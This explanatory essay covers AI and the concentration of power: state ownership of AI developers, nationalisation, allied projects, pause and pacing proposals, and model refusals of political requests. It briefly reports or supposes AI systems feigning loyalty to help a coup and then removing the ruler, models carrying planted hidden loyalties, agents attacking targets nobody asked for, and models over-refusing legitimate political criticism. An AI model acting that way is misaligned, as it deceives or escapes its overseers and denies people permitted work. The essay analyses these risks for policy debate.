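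Chinese censors often leave up harsh criticism of the government but remove posts that could bring people together, according to earlier research cited in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The paper tests whether ten AI models make the same distinction. Chinese models refused the same political requests more often when they concerned China than when they concerned a foreign or fictional country. These models were also more likely to refuse requests that would mobilise people, even for a peaceful rally in support of the government.

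Different training data or design choices might explain part of this, so Liu and colleagues don't claim that Chinese regulation caused it. American models have a milder version of the problem if caution leads them to refuse requests to criticize governments that punish criticism. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports that models refused 34% of requests for political criticism of restrictive places and 14% of those about permissive ones. Refusals are harder for researchers to count than deleted posts, which leave a gap, because only the user sees a refusal.

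Surveillance is the best-supported part of the argument, since governments already use it to find and suppress opponents. But it doesn't let anyone rule alone, because someone still has to make the arrests. It also deprives rulers of information if people become too frightened to complain about a corrupt official or a food shortage. Rulers could recover some of that information by reading private messages, unless people also stopped writing down what they think.

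### Rivals, factories and copied models

Other companies and countries also have strong AI, and they would resist anyone who tried to dominate them. The leading American developers have usually been within months of one another. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a small lead can grow even if everyone follows the same growth path, provided the growth rate keeps rising.

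For example, suppose a developer's ability is proportional to 1 ÷ m, where m is the months left until its growth would become infinite, and one developer is three months ahead of another. When the leader has 12 months left, the follower has 15, so the leader is 1.25 times as capable. With three months left the ratio is 2, and with one month left it is 4. Under steady exponential growth the ratio would never change. Nothing actually becomes infinite, and a shortage of chips or electricity could flatten the curve long before the last month. Nobody has shown that AI will follow a curve like this, so the reply shows that a small gap could become large but gives little reason to expect that it will.

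Rivalry between countries also does little to protect people from their own governments. Four decades of American rivalry didn't give Soviet citizens a say in their government. Fear of a rival can even increase the danger, because a government that expects a war may automate its army before anyone has checked whose orders the machines will follow.

Physical limits look like a better safeguard, at least for now. An army of drones needs motors, batteries, explosives and spare parts, and people still make, move and repair most of these things. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and could fall below $1 with mass production, but says they need much more technical progress to match people at every task. A ruler would also keep needing chips from TSMC and machines from ASML, so foreign suppliers could refuse to cooperate even if domestic workers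 no longer could. These limits are a weaker safeguard against a quick coup, because chips already in use would keep running without new deliveries and plotters would need to control only a few key places, not a self-sufficient economy.

Powerful models may also spread too fast for anyone to monopolise them. Open-weight models have usually been around four months behind the strongest models, so opposition parties and journalists could soon have tools almost as good as the government's. These would help them a lot with finding loopholes, checking official claims or planning a campaign. They would help less against force, because a government with large data centres can run far more copies of the same model and has weapons, such as tanks, that its opponents lack. Their fast spread also gives criminals better tools, which governments can use to justify more surveillance.

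### Losing power to the AI

Someone who seizes power with AI may not keep it. If the AI only pretends to be loyal, it could help with the coup and then remove the new ruler. Forethought thinks such a coup might well succeed for a while. The risk should make a sensible plotter hesitate only if he suspects the AI is deceiving him, and a good deception would keep him from suspecting it. People who attempt coups already accept a high chance of prison or death, so some would presumably take this risk too.

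A ruler could also lose control to AI without being betrayed. If he has replaced his advisers with AI, he learns about the country from its reports, chooses among options it has prepared and relies on it to carry out his choice. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes officials who still sign the documents while the computer systems determine which policies are possible. No government is in that position yet, and one that kept competent people in its ministries could probably avoid it. But ruling through AI appeals to a ruler because he doesn't need those people, and once he has dismissed them, he has nobody to ask whether the reports are true.

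## Would one state-backed project be safer than several firms?

Someone trying to seize power needs access to the strongest models, so the danger depends partly on who owns and runs the projects that build them. Competing firms can sell to a government's opponents and expose one another's misconduct, but they may also race each other, and one may become too powerful to restrain. A state strong enough to take over those firms gains the same power that people feared the firms would have. Reducing the risk from firms in this way therefore increases the risk from the state, and vice versa.

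There are several options between leaving the firms alone and seizing them:

- Private firms keep their models but need a licence to train or release the strongest ones.
- The government owns shares in the firms, which otherwise carry on as before.
- The government and the firms build frontier models together in a public-private partnership.
- The government nationalises the firms and runs them itself.
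- Several countries own and run one project.

More public ownership doesn't always mean more public control. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes how tightly the US government controls companies owned by private shareholders, such as Lockheed Martin and Boeing. The government is their main customer, vets their staff, puts its own people in their factories and limits foreign investors. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can.) Lutnick's order in June likewise made Anthropic withdraw two models, although the government didn't own the company.

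### What a government gets for its shares

On June 5, 2026, President Trump confirmed that his administration was considering taking stakes in the big AI developers. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a plan in which OpenAI would donate shares to the government and a fund would pass some of the profits to American households. White House officials had been discussing this with Sam Altman for more than a year. Altman later suggested that each leading developer give the government 5%, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026).

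A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would claim half of every "systemically important" AI company, from developers to chipmakers, and pay every American a yearly sum. In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, a Lawfare article, Wu (2026) asks which forms of ownership redistribute the money from AI and which strengthen public oversight. The distinction matters because a shareholder can receive dividends without having any say in how the company is run.

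The US government's stake in Intel shows that state ownership can bring almost no oversight. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or about $8.9 billion, which made it Intel's largest shareholder with 9.9%. But Fortune (2026) reports that the stake comes with no board seat and no right to information, and that the government promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

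By November 2026 the US government had bought stakes in 40 companies, in fields such as chips, minerals and nuclear energy. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen 2026, also in Lawfare) calls these stakes bids for control. The Intel stake doesn't seem to be a bid for voting control, but officials may still influence the company informally. Much of the money for the shares came from grants the government had already promised Intel, and a company that depends on officials for grants and licences may follow their hints whatever its shareholder agreement says. Outsiders can't easily see such hints, so informal influence may be harder to check than a seat on the board.

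A 5% stake in an AI developer would probably bring little formal control. At Anthropic, the founders could still outvote all other shareholders combined on most matters. Payouts to the public would also be modest at first. If five developers worth $1 trillion each gave up 5%, a public fund holding the stakes would have $250 billion. If it paid out 4% a year, each American would get about $30 a year.

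Government shares in AI companies can even weaken oversight, because a regulator who delays a model lowers the value of the government's own investment. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026), Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that AI companies expect to gain more from favourable policies than they lose by giving up shares. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies want insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. Outsiders cannot be sure of the companies' motives, but the government has a conflict of interest whatever those motives are.

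By contrast, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that Trump's stakes could help a later government take direct control of boardrooms. A government that only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need shares, since Congress could pass a law giving inspectors access to the model.

### An allied partnership in five phases

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies. The closest model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared the costs of an American-led project and got access according to what they paid. Belfield admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns. The AI partnership would grow in five phases:

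1. The governments agree on a pilot project and order the next generation of AI chips in advance.
2. The partnership builds a data centre, trains a frontier model under strict testing, and gives its members access.
3. If the pilot succeeds, members pay for newer chips and a larger model, and decide again every year or two whether to continue.
4. The remaining private and national projects join.
5. The partnership agrees on monitoring with adversaries such as China, which stay outside.

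In the fourth phase, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to the partnership for a set period. Once the partnership had trained its model, it could pass the chips on to licensed companies. The governments wouldn't ban anyone from training a frontier model, but companies outside the partnership would always be working with older hardware. They could still train smaller models or build on the partnership's models.

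Belfield acknowledges that this could take frontier development "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". If the four were equal in size, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration would rise from 2,500 to 10,000. His main defence is that rising costs are already leaving frontier AI to a tiny number of companies. Five American developers were still working on a very large scale at the end of 2025, although his expectation was reasonable in 2024. Costs may yet force some of them out, but merging them now would reduce their number much sooner.

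Belfield ranks a private, a national and an allied project on seven criteria. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an arms race and resistance to misuse. It comes second to the national project on security, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgments, and he doesn't claim they settle the matter.

The ranking for misuse looks too generous to an allied project. Such a project is supposed to be harder to misuse because several governments take part, but Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions and merely consult the others. The data centres would be in the United States, guarded by American security agencies. An ally that objected could leave, and the Netherlands could then withhold chipmaking machines, or Taiwan chips, for the next model, but this would not affect any model the partnership had already trained. Taiwan would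 also think hard before leaving, because it relies on the United States for its defence.

### Seizing the companies

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to go much further. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 30, 2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs. He points to a draft bill from Anthropic that would let regulators block a model if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. Ackerman unfairly describes this as permission to kill up to 50 people, though a threshold for blocking a model doesn't make smaller disasters legal. But he has good reason to be uneasy when a company drafts the threshold for its own regulator.

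Some readers thought he wanted a bailout, so in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) he explained that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act against them. The law is a serious obstacle. The act mainly gives the government priority as a customer, and the US Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court also stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills because Congress hadn't authorised it. Congress could vote to buy the AI companies, but Belfield expects the price to be in the trillions.

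Even a lawful seizure leaves the problem of who would run the companies afterwards. Ackerman objects that the AI industry is embedding itself in the security state, and nationalisation could easily complete that process. If this happened in 2026, the new owner would be an administration that, according to a federal judge, wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it.

Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose a more careful plan in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. If the two companies failed financially, their research would move to national laboratories supervised by Congress. Their computing would become a regulated utility with local or regional owners, like water or electricity. Separating research from computing is a good idea, because the people who designed the models wouldn't also control all the machines that run them. But the plan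 depends on a collapse that hadn't happened by late 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was still growing fast.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute rejects all of these plans. He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation, and thinks both rest on the mistaken idea that AI is too important to leave to competition. He thinks the way to discover which ideas work is to let many firms try them in a market. DeepSeek's cheap reasoning model is an example of an advance that a single American laboratory might have missed. But the argument is weaker against a donated 5% stake without votes, which leaves the company free to choose its own methods. It also depends on competition continuing, and people who fear a runaway leader doubt that it will.

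### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a poor model of accountability, though supporters of a national AI project often cite it as a comparison. The government hid the money from the Cabinet and from all of Congress except a handful of its leaders. Vice-president Harry Truman learned about the project only after President Roosevelt died. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists, but the Americans excluded them from decisions and denied them the bomb after the war.

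The secrecy didn't keep information from the Soviet Union either. Several spies passed it on, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with British citizenship. The government also had no bomb industry to absorb, while an AI project would have to take over companies with investors, competitors and around a billion users. People outside would notice if those companies stopped releasing models, so complete secrecy would be harder, but a government could still hide what its best model was doing.

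### Shares for the rest of the world

Bostrom points out that American nationalisation would leave out 95.8% of the world's population, and he argues instead for what he calls open global investment. Under this model, one or more private companies would develop AGI, and people, pension funds and governments around the world, including rivals such as China, could buy shares. The host government would still set safety rules and could block a product or halt development.

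Bostrom compares inequality under the two arrangements using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. If Americans shared a national project equally and foreigners got nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's existing share ownership. Wide share ownership would therefore be somewhat less unequal than the national project, but still extremely unequal, and people without savings would have almost no direct influence.

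Share ownership is also a poor guide to control. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, ordinary shares have one vote each and founders' shares have 1,000. If founders' shares made up 1% of the company and ordinary shares the rest, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer to spread votes widely too, but founders may not agree.

The plan only works if foreign investors trust the United States not to seize the company. Bostrom suggests treaties, public pledges and data centres in several countries. More radically, a group of foreign governments could hold digital keys, and American data centres would stop running unless enough of those governments kept sending approval. It's hard to imagine Congress accepting that. Protections that help the company resist a power-hungry president would also help it resist a responsible one.

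Shareholders may also lose access to the product. Under an order like Lutnick's, a Norwegian pension fund with shares in Anthropic couldn't keep the models available in Norway. Bostrom accepts that China would continue its own AI projects under such conditions. He thinks a share in the profits might make China race a little less hard, which is plausible.

An international project could give other countries a say in AGI development without requiring them to buy shares in AI companies. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* models such a project on Intelsat, a group of countries that built a global satellite network and allocated votes largely by how much each country invested in and used it. The main benefits Forethought sees are a monopoly on AGI and a lower risk that the leading country slides into dictatorship. The monopoly would be hard to secure,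 because a rival could build its own AI, as the Soviet Union built its own satellite network in response to Intelsat. Governments would have to forbid competing projects as well as start a joint one.

### The options on the same four questions

The table compares a typical version of each option. A badly designed version could be much worse.

| Option | Who could misuse the system | Who could stop them | Protection of the weights | Racing |
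|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private firms | Company leaders | Regulators, courts, competitors | Weak unless the state sets high standards | Continues within the rules |
| Government stakes | Company leaders, or officials who pressure them | The same, but the regulator gains from higher profits | Little change | Little change |
| Open global investment | Company leaders | Regulators, courts, shareholders with enough votes | Similar to private firms | Foreign investors may race less |
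| Allied partnership | The US government | Congress, courts, allies who can withhold supplies | Strong, with more governments to infiltrate | Ends between members |
| Nationalisation | The head of government | Congress and courts | Potentially the strongest | Ends at home, may grow abroad |
| Multinational project | The project's leaders or its host country | Member governments | Difficult with staff from many countries | Ends only if members close their own projects |

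The most detailed comparison of one project with several is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. Its clearest finding about misuse is that planting a hidden loyalty in a model would probably be easier in a single project, because no Western competitor would have the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. A single project would also have less reason to sell its best models, because no competitor could win its customers. Because the president has limited time, the White House could become much more closely involved with one project than with five.

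The weights might be safer in one place. Researchers at RAND defined five security levels, the third of which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. In 2024 none of the leading companies met it. Belfield writes that protection against hostile states could require windowless rooms, bans on personal phones, and background checks that exclude many foreigners. Companies are unlikely to accept these measures unless their competitors have to do the same. But a government could improve security by imposing the same rules on several firms, without merging them. One huge project would also attract more determined spies, and might employ as many people who could leak its secrets as several firms would.

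The best argument for a merger is that it could reduce racing. One project would have no Western competitor to beat, and a larger lead over China could give it time to stop and test a dangerous model. But regulation could also slow a race between firms, and competition sometimes makes companies safer, for example when they look for flaws in one another's models. China might respond to a merger by combining its own projects or trying harder to steal the model weights. If American leaders had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to slow down later.

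Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought conclude that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they stress that this is very uncertain. The conclusion depends heavily on how likely one thinks AI is to escape human control. Suppose merging the projects cut that risk by a fifth but added three percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes were equally bad. Someone who put the risk of losing control at 10% would oppose the merger, because it would remove two points of risk and add three, while someone who put it at 30% would favor it, because it would remove six. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk from misaligned AI below 10%, so people who are more pessimistic about it could accept most of their analysis and still want a merger.

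Hadshar and Davidson also think good design matters more than the number of projects. For example, a single project could do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then hand its models to private companies to adapt and sell. Or several firms could continue, but a central body would have to approve any much more capable model. They recognise that the first design has a weakness, because they have seen no reliable way to make a project respect its limits once it had enormous power.

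A government that licenses several firms can still merge them later if the race between them becomes too dangerous, but a single project may be much harder to split up. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the first project to build AGI in a very rapid takeoff could decide what happens next, and it would give power back only if it chose to. This favours starting with several closely regulated firms, unless a race between them is likely to cause a disaster before anyone can step in.

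## How do these worries lead to calls for a pause?

Licences, public shareholdings, partnerships and nationalisation all leave somebody in charge of the next frontier model. People who trust none of the candidates can argue that nobody should build it yet. Advocates of a pause rarely set this argument out step by step, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Whoever has the strongest AI systems will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.
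2. The likely holders are a few firms or a state.
3. Present checks can't restrain either of them.
4. Better checks take longer to build than the systems do.
5. Governments can enforce a pause.
6. So development should stop until the better checks exist.

The argument for a pause doesn't require certainty about the danger. If the first four claims each independently had an 80% chance of being true, there would be a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that all four were true. Few people would accept those odds of living under a power that nobody can restrain. Enforcement has to be more reliable, because if only careful developers stop, careless ones will end up with the strongest systems.

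### Who would hold the advantage?

The case for a decisive advantage is mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that anyone who built a superintelligence that served their aims might gain economic, military or technological power that nobody could match. (They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a nonprofit, and their paper contains a draft treaty.)

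No model in 2026 gives its owner that kind of power, so the claim is a forecast. It would be wrong if AI kept improving steadily, followers stayed a few months behind, and armies still needed people. But a forecast can justify stopping early. Scher and colleagues note that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities. Once such a model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one, which requires much more intrusive inspections.

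Scher and colleagues expect a private company to build the first superintelligence, possibly with government help, and think that perhaps one to ten people would control it. That is a plausible guess, since seven founders will hold most of the votes at Anthropic. New competitors and open-weight models are the best evidence against such narrow control. They also make a decisive advantage less likely, because a leader has little time to use its lead if others catch up in four months. Anyone who expects a few people to hold a decisive advantage therefore has to expect the leader to pull away, probably by automating AI research.

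### Are the checks too weak, and too slow to build?

Present checks seem to work slowly and unreliably, and might fail against someone much stronger than today's companies and governments. There is plenty of evidence that they are weak. The White House Accord has no penalties, and Basu summed up its terms for the companies as "police yourselves". Lutnick cut off worldwide access to two models with one letter, and no court ever ruled on whether he had the authority to do so. But some checks have worked. Judge Lin ruled against the Pentagon when it tried to punish Anthropic as a warning to others.

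The claim that nothing can restrain a frontier developer is also hard to reconcile with the claim that governments can enforce a pause. If no institution could restrain the developer, none could make it stop training. Advocates need a narrower claim, that governments can stop companies but can't supervise them well, and that only other states can restrain a state. This is plausible because stopping a company's training is simpler than supervising it. It is much easier for an inspector to find out whether 100,000 chips are training a model than whether that model has a hidden loyalty.

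Supervision might also give false comfort. In one popular plan, a company has to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. The auditors would have to rely on judgment calls, under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and companies could carry on much as before with the auditors' approval. Westover also objects that the plan relies on stopping only when danger is close.

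In June, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. In four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies, while Congress passed no general law on frontier models. Governments can move fast when they're frightened, as the June order showed, but their fastest actions have given officials more power over companies. Limits on officials usually take longer, because the officials have to agree to them or be outvoted.

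A pause might not help if nobody used the time well. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models were then so limited that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a good objection to a pause for alignment research, but a weaker one to a pause meant to prevent a concentration of power, because legislators didn't need a stronger model to protect whistleblowers or decide whose orders military AI should follow. They could have started in 2023 and mostly didn't, which is also a reason to doubt that they would use a pause now.

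### Could governments enforce a pause?

Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, inspectors would mainly look for chips. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing AI chips, and inspectors would track new ones as factories produced them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow smaller runs without permission.

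The chip limit helps enforce the training limits. Running at half speed, 16 H100s do about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so they would reach 10²² operations in about two weeks but would need four years to reach 10²⁴. A small company could therefore train modest models without an inspector in the building, but it couldn't secretly complete a banned run soon enough for it to be useful.

Better training methods would gradually undo this. The draft's designers cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² (3^4.2 is about 100), and anyone could train it without asking permission.

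For this reason the treaty would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would check on these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This would give governments a lot of power, though the draft leaves room for safeguards such as narrow legal authority and joint control by several countries.

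Enforcement would fail if someone found a way to build powerful AI with few chips, if a government hid a large data centre, or if the United States or China refused to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They acknowledge that in 2025 neither government was worried enough to sign such a treaty, and suggest starting with smaller steps that build trust.

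### What would the proposals stop?

Four well-known texts show how much advocates of a pause rely on worries about power. The oldest is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technology. The institute also published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) has its own plan for a treaty, and the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the most detailed of the four.

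| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | Who would enforce it | Is power a main reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The laboratories, or governments if they didn't act quickly | No, secondary |
| Statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it | Not specified | One of several |
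| PauseAI, October 2024 version | Training of general AI more powerful than GPT-4 | Until people can build it safely and keep it under democratic control | A new international agency, with individual countries free to start first | Yes, alongside safety |
| MIRI draft treaty, November 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | Until the danger has passed, possibly decades | A coalition led by the United States and China | No, secondary |

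The 2023 letter objects to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", but it says more about propaganda, lost jobs and machines that might outsmart and replace people. It also asked for less than its reputation suggests. Companies could have continued most AI research and kept selling their existing systems, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). More than 31,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory announced a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he founded xAI.

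The 2025 statement replaced the six-month term with two conditions, one scientific and one about public support. The scientific condition addresses loss of control but doesn't specify who should be able to control the system, so a superintelligence that perfectly obeyed one chief executive could meet it. Only the public support condition would block that executive, and the statement doesn't explain how to measure that support. The lack of detail probably made the statement easier to sign, and the Future of Life Institute now counts more than 134,000 signatures.

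PauseAI is the most explicit about power. Its campaigners consider superintelligence too powerful for any single company or country to control, and would allow it only under "strong democratic control". Under their proposal, a developer would need to guarantee safety before training any general model with more than 10¹² parameters, more than 10²⁵ operations of training, or abilities likely to exceed GPT-4's. Developers had long since passed GPT-4 by late 2026, so these limits would cover nearly every serious new general model. Developers would also need the agency's approval for much smaller training runs, perhaps starting at a billion parameters, a size that fits on an ordinary laptop.

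The MIRI draft sets its training limit at a tenth of PauseAI's. Training DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the computing that the draft would permit. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues want the halt mainly because they expect a misaligned superintelligence to take over. They think humanity could probably survive concentrated power, but they list it among the problems that governments should use the halt to address.

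These different reasons for a pause matter most when someone has to decide whether to end it. If researchers solved alignment, the case based on losing control would largely disappear, but the case based on power would get stronger, because whoever held the strongest model could rely on it completely. None of the four texts defines which checks on power would be good enough, so someone who wants a pause mainly because of power would have to define them. PauseAI leaves "democratic control" undefined, and the MIRI draft lets world leaders add a condition about power if they wish.

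### Slowing down without stopping

By 2026 many people in the industry preferred to talk about pacing, which means slowing AI progress without stopping it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks a pause would be a mistake because development would later resume from a worse position. Pacing would let governments allow faster progress when security is good and slow it when institutions can't cope. But he complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define it as moderating when AI above a certain level of ability appears in a country or the world. That definition includes a long pause, so supporters of a pause and supporters of pacing disagree less than their slogans make it seem.

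The word became popular through *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that employees of frontier AI companies published in July 2026. By September, 1,386 people had signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They mainly feared that AI research done by AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and they said that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone.

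The letter is good evidence that people who build these systems are worried, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a slowdown, because they asked for the option of one and left open who would decide to use it. It also doesn't mention concentrated power. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, signed but added that pacing works only if it is international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

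The public might go further than the letter. PauseAI cites polls from 2024 or earlier in which 64% to 69% of Americans supported a pause. A campaign group will pick polls that support its case, and opinions may have changed since. The figures also don't show that people support a pause because they worry about concentrated power, as they may be thinking about their jobs or their children's homework.

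### Amodei's plan

Earlier in 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* had called even a substantial slowdown untenable, but by September he wanted one. He had noticed that AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet.

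His September plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and speed, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Coordination between companies needs government support, partly because competitors who agree to slow down may break the law.

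Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into five principles for legislation in November:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies assess a new frontier model whenever they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test frontier models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with roughly the access of an employee check whether safety measures work as the company describes.
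4. **A speed limit.** A company waits, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build later ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of ability until safety and security have improved to match.

The government could block internal training and use as well as commercial releases. This closes a gap in Anthropic's June proposal, which might have let a company keep using a model it couldn't sell. It would check companies but also give officials a new power. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so poor, but still prefers giving officials this power to trusting the companies.

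Amodei also thinks that US states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying a federal law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses this view in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Under these rules, a federal official who was lenient with a favoured company couldn't stop California or a jury from acting against it.

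Anthropic took some steps without waiting for a law. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will postpone training further if necessary. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

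Outsiders can't easily tell how much the training delay set Anthropic back. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would spend the pause on their later training stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish their findings.

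### How much time would this buy?

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. He estimates that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

A waiting period does more because it applies to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to calculate how long one would delay superintelligence (ASI) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a stricter measure. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, auditors would check, and only 15% could go to research that makes models more capable. In the paper's example, a company starts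 at 64% and moves most of that to serving customers and safety research.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks before it can do nearly all office work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days before superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
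| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months before automated AI research, 3.5 to 5 months before AI can do nearly all office work | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days before superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year before AI research by AI takes off | Larsen and Dean |

All of these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or use its model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They are also very uncertain, and the ones for waiting periods assume that the rule applies the whole time AI is speeding up its own development. But if they're roughly right, the waiting periods fall well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing would bring. A few months would be useful for fixing a known security problem, but it's hardly enough time to pass a law, set up an agency and hire inspectors.

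### Would authoritarian states go first?

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The first reason matters most here because it makes the worry about concentrated power a reason not to pause. If democracies stopped and China didn't, the decisive advantage would go to a government that courts and voters can't restrain.

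This is a strong objection to an American pause without China. By Amodei's own estimate, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a long pause would use up the whole lead. It's a weaker objection to a treaty that binds both countries, where the question is whether China would sign and whether inspectors could catch it cheating. Amodei wants talks with China and praises the White House for agreeing in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, though the hotline doesn't commit either side to slow down.

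A simple calculation illustrates why a company might refuse to pause alone but support a pause under a treaty. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggests that Anthropic might see an 80% chance of things going well if it builds very powerful AI quickly, and 60% if a competitor does. Suppose things are certain to go well if nobody builds it, and let q be the chance that somebody else does after Anthropic stops. If Anthropic stops, things go well with probability 1 − 0.4q, which is higher than 80% only if q is below one half. A company that stops alone probably faces a q close to 1, so on these numbers it should continue. A well-enforced treaty could lower q enough to make stopping the better choice.

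An American slowdown might also slow China a little. Lifland and colleagues argue that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and fewer new methods to steal. An American lead could therefore last longer than the number of months by which the United States is ahead, but this benefit would end once Chinese developers caught up and had to make progress on their own. Mowshowitz adds that the United States has other ways to hold China back, and supports the chip bills in Congress for that reason.

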